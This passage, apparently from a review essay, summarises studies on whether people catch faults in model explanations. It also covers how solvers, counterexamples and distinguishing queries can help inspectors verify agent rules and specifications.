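People may notice fewer of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model added up weighted features, including $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Only some participants saw the weights, but both groups saw the same resulting price.

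The model's price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was far too high, since the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000. Someone who noticed this should have given a much lower price. In three of the experiments, people who saw the weights stayed significantly closer to the model's price than people who didn't. The last column gives this gap in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics.

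| Experiment | Procedure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,250 people) | Guess the model's price, see it, then give your own | 0.19 |
| 2 (750 people) | The same, with prices cut to a tenth | 0.34 |
| 3 (1,000 people) | Give your own price before hearing about the model | 0.01 |
| 4 (800 people), no warning | See the model's price, then give your own | 0.37 |
| 4, with a warning | The same, with a message about the unusual mix of rooms | 0.00 |

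People who saw the weights of a model with only two features were the best at predicting its output, which is a single-case check, but this didn't help them correct the mistake. Participants with no model did better on the unusual apartments than those who had one, whether or not its weights were visible.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the effect to information overload: people are too occupied with the weights to notice that an apartment is unusual. In the first two experiments, people guessed the model's output first, and may also have stuck to the high price they had just calculated. The fourth experiment left out that step and the gap remained, so this can't be the whole explanation. Information overload doesn't fully explain the effect either, because a model with eight weights didn't affect error detection clearly more than one with two. Perhaps any visible calculation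 draws attention away from the apartment.

Having people make their own estimate first seemed to help, and so did warning them about the odd apartment. The warning had a less clear effect on a second apartment, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The gap for that apartment shrank from 0.35 to 0.16, and the remaining gap may or may not be due to chance. Such a warning also requires a person or software to have already identified the case as unusual.

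The researchers themselves used the weights to find a fault. They could see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they chose the odd apartments to test this. They were searching for cases in which the model would fail, while their participants were estimating one price at a time. An inspector with a policy summary can search in the same way, so the experiments give little reason to hide the rules from inspectors and more reason not to assume that a passenger who can see the rules will notice when one gives a bad result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues add that decision trees or rule lists might produce different results from the weighted sums they tested.

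### Facts that readers add

A reader can also overlook a missing condition by assuming that it is there. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied how often people read things into an explanation. They showed 200 people, mostly without a technical background, four explanations of programs that predict the risk of a disease:

- the complete model, which was either a decision tree or a regression equation
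- a ranking of the features by importance
- a chart of how two features affect one patient's prediction
- a sentence naming changes that would turn a high risk into a low one

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other. For example, the ranking shows that glucose matters most overall, but not whether more glucose raises or lowers the risk.

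"Cannot infer" was the right answer to half of the questions, but participants chose it less than a quarter of the time. They did best on the open statements when given the sentence about changes, but only 39% were right, compared with 33% for guessing among the three answers. Participants given the chart or the ranking were the most accurate about what these showed (85% and 68%), but were worse at recognising what these left out. With the ranking and the complete model, those who wrongly thought they could judge an open statement were more confident than those who realised they couldn't.

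Only 50% of people's answers about what the complete model did show were correct. Many people also assumed that the first test in a decision tree was the most important, which isn't necessarily true. However, a complete tree determines every prediction, so a patient reader can work out a lot from it. The line between what it shows and what it leaves open is therefore less clear than for a chart of two features.

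Xuan and colleagues didn't plant any faults, so their study doesn't show that people miss faults for this reason, but they might. The merging rule ¬L ∧ (F ∨ R) has no condition about the exit. An owner who assumes that any sensible driver stays out of the left lane before an exit may read that condition into the rule and not notice that it is missing.

Zhang and colleagues based their conclusion about invented facts on 29 participants, who marked false or illogical statements in the rescue agent's explanations. What participants marked was not significantly related to what was false, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that people can't detect invented facts. By the paper's figures, a false statement could have made the odds of a participant marking an explanation anywhere from four times lower to ten times higher. The interviews are more informative, and suggest that people may also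 tolerate an explanation they know doesn't fit. Some participants recognised that an explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but liked it just as much or more, since it might be true of an agent with a different policy.

If people tend to overlook errors, showing them errors on purpose might be good training. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* tested a version of this idea with 39 people, who learned how two simulated robots choose routes. For example, they learned when a taxi should avoid mud. During training, one group predicted routes, and a second group predicted routes and explained their predictions. The third group saw a wrong route, explained the error and corrected it. The wrong routes were based on mistakes that participants commonly made in earlier studies.

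The groups didn't differ significantly in how well they predicted new routes, either immediately or when 30 participants returned 24 to 36 hours later. According to the abstract, incorrect examples and explanations improved retention, but the changes between the two tests didn't differ significantly between groups either (p = 0.59 for the number of correct routes). With 8 to 14 people per group, the study was likely to detect only a large effect. Because the third group knew that the routes were wrong and the final tests asked for predictions, the study can't show whether the training helps people notice a fault that nobody has pointed out.

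### Letting a solver find the bad case

In the ASQ-IT study, participants had to think of the situation that would reveal the fault. A solver, which is a program that either finds a state satisfying a formula or proves that there is none, can do this search instead. The inspector states a property that should always hold, and the solver searches for a state in which the rule violates it. If there is one, the solver returns it as a counterexample, and the inspector judges what the agent does there. If there is none, the rule has the property in every state.

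Suppose someone copying out the merging rule's DNF drops ¬L from the second term:

(¬L ∧ F) ∨ R

The inspector states that the car must never merge left when there is a car to the left. To look for a violation, the solver combines the rule with L:

((¬L ∧ F) ∨ R) ∧ L

When L is true, the first term is false, so R must be true. The solver may therefore return a state with a car on each side and none in front, for which the rule's output is "merge left". The inspector can see that this would cause a crash without reading the formula.

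The solver can do the same with the CNF of this rule or with a decision diagram. The search time can depend on the form, but the form matters much less to the inspector, who sees only the counterexample. If the rule summarises a learned agent, the result applies only to the summary, so the inspector should also test the agent itself in that state.

A solver also covers more than the query tool in ASQ-IT, which searches recordings. When that tool finds no clip of a dangerous merge, the situation may never have occurred in the recordings. The solver checks every state that the predicates can describe, though some of these may be impossible on a real road.

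People should be good at judging a single case, since they answered over 90% of the questions about single cases correctly in the 2019 experiment. The apartment studies show that people can still accept a bad result they are looking at. But a counterexample is labeled as violating a requirement, much as the message in the fourth experiment pointed out the odd apartment, so people may pay more attention to it.

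### When the requirement is wrong

This method depends on the inspector stating the right property, and people misstate properties too. Even attendees at a symposium on temporal logic got about a third of the formulas wrong. In pilot studies for ASQ-IT, people typed requests in plain English, such as "The Frog can hop away from vehicles", but these were often too ambiguous for the software.

Menus seem to help. Amitai and colleagues tested their menus on 40 laypeople, excluding two who rushed, and asked them to match queries with clips or descriptions. On four of the six questions, about 90% chose the right answer from four options. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or misunderstanding the conditions on what happens during a clip. Someone who confuses "behind" with "in front of" in practice will get clips with the cars in the wrong order and may notice the mistake.

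A counterexample can expose a misstated property in the same way. Suppose an engineer restores the missing ¬L, so the rule is again ¬L ∧ (F ∨ R). The owner requires the car to merge left whenever there is a car in front. The solver returns a state with cars in front and to the left, where the driver stays in its lane. The owner sees that the driver is right to stay, and that the requirement should apply only when the left lane is free.

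This works because the requirement was too strict, whereas one that is too weak may produce no counterexample. Suppose the owner wants to rule out both merging left into an occupied lane and merging left just before an exit, but writes "never merge left when there is a car to the left and my exit is next", using "and" instead of "or". The solver finds no violation, because the driver never merges left when there is a car to the left. The owner is reassured, but the driver will still merge left just before its exit if the left lane is free and there is a car in front.

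To catch this mistake, software could compare the requirement with a likely alternative and ask the owner about a state in which the two differ: "The left lane is free, there is a car in front and your exit is next. May the car merge left?" If the owner answers "no", the requirement needs an "or".

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) presents software that asks questions of this kind about temporal logic. The user doesn't have to write a formula. The software keeps a list of formulas, up to a certain size, that fit the user's answers so far. It picks two, shows the user a sequence of events that only one of them allows, and asks whether the sequence is acceptable.

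In their example, a robot picks up objects and delivers them. One formula requires a delivery at some point after every pickup, while another also forbids a second pickup before the delivery. The sequence "pick up, pick up, deliver" satisfies only the first, so the user eliminates one formula by accepting or rejecting the sequence. The software found the intended formula after the user had judged 16 sequences, or 20 without a hint in plain English. In tests with 36 target formulas, it found all of them when it compared every remaining candidate, using an average of fewer than seven questions beyond ten initial examples.

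However, the "user" in these tests was a program that always answered correctly. A wrong answer would remove the intended formula from the list. Someone who is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, has a 44% chance of answering 16 questions without a mistake. The software could repeat some questions to catch such errors, but this would mean more work for the user.

Two other recent papers try to catch wrong specifications before anyone relies on them. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) examines whether GPT-5 can write test cases that expose errors in specifications written in Alloy, a language for specifying software. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) adds a feedback step after software translates an English requirement into signal temporal logic, so that translation errors can be caught before further analysis.

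None of the experiments described so far gave people a solver's counterexamples and measured whether they found more faults. Hurley and colleagues came closest. Their participants drew their own trajectories and did not do significantly better than the control group, but they had to find a losing trajectory themselves, which a solver would do for them. The scoring may also have hidden some of the benefit. People in the group with feedback could give up on a question after three failed attempts and guess, and the researchers counted every such guess as wrong. Counterexamples might help most with unsafe specifications, since participants in the study by Siu and colleagues misjudged these more often than safe ones.

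Nor do any of these studies compare CNF, DNF and decision diagrams on fault-finding. Booth and colleagues included faulty agents, but asked only what they would do. For a reader without a solver, the form might well matter, because the dropped ¬L looks different in each one. In the DNF, (¬L ∧ F) ∨ R, the second term visibly lacks ¬L. The CNF is

(¬L ∨ R) ∧ (F ∨ R)

Here ¬L is still present, and the reader has to notice that the R beside it creates an exception. In a diagram that tests R first, one arrow leads from "car to the right" to "merge left" without a test of the left lane. Researchers could plant this fault in all three forms and count how many readers find it.
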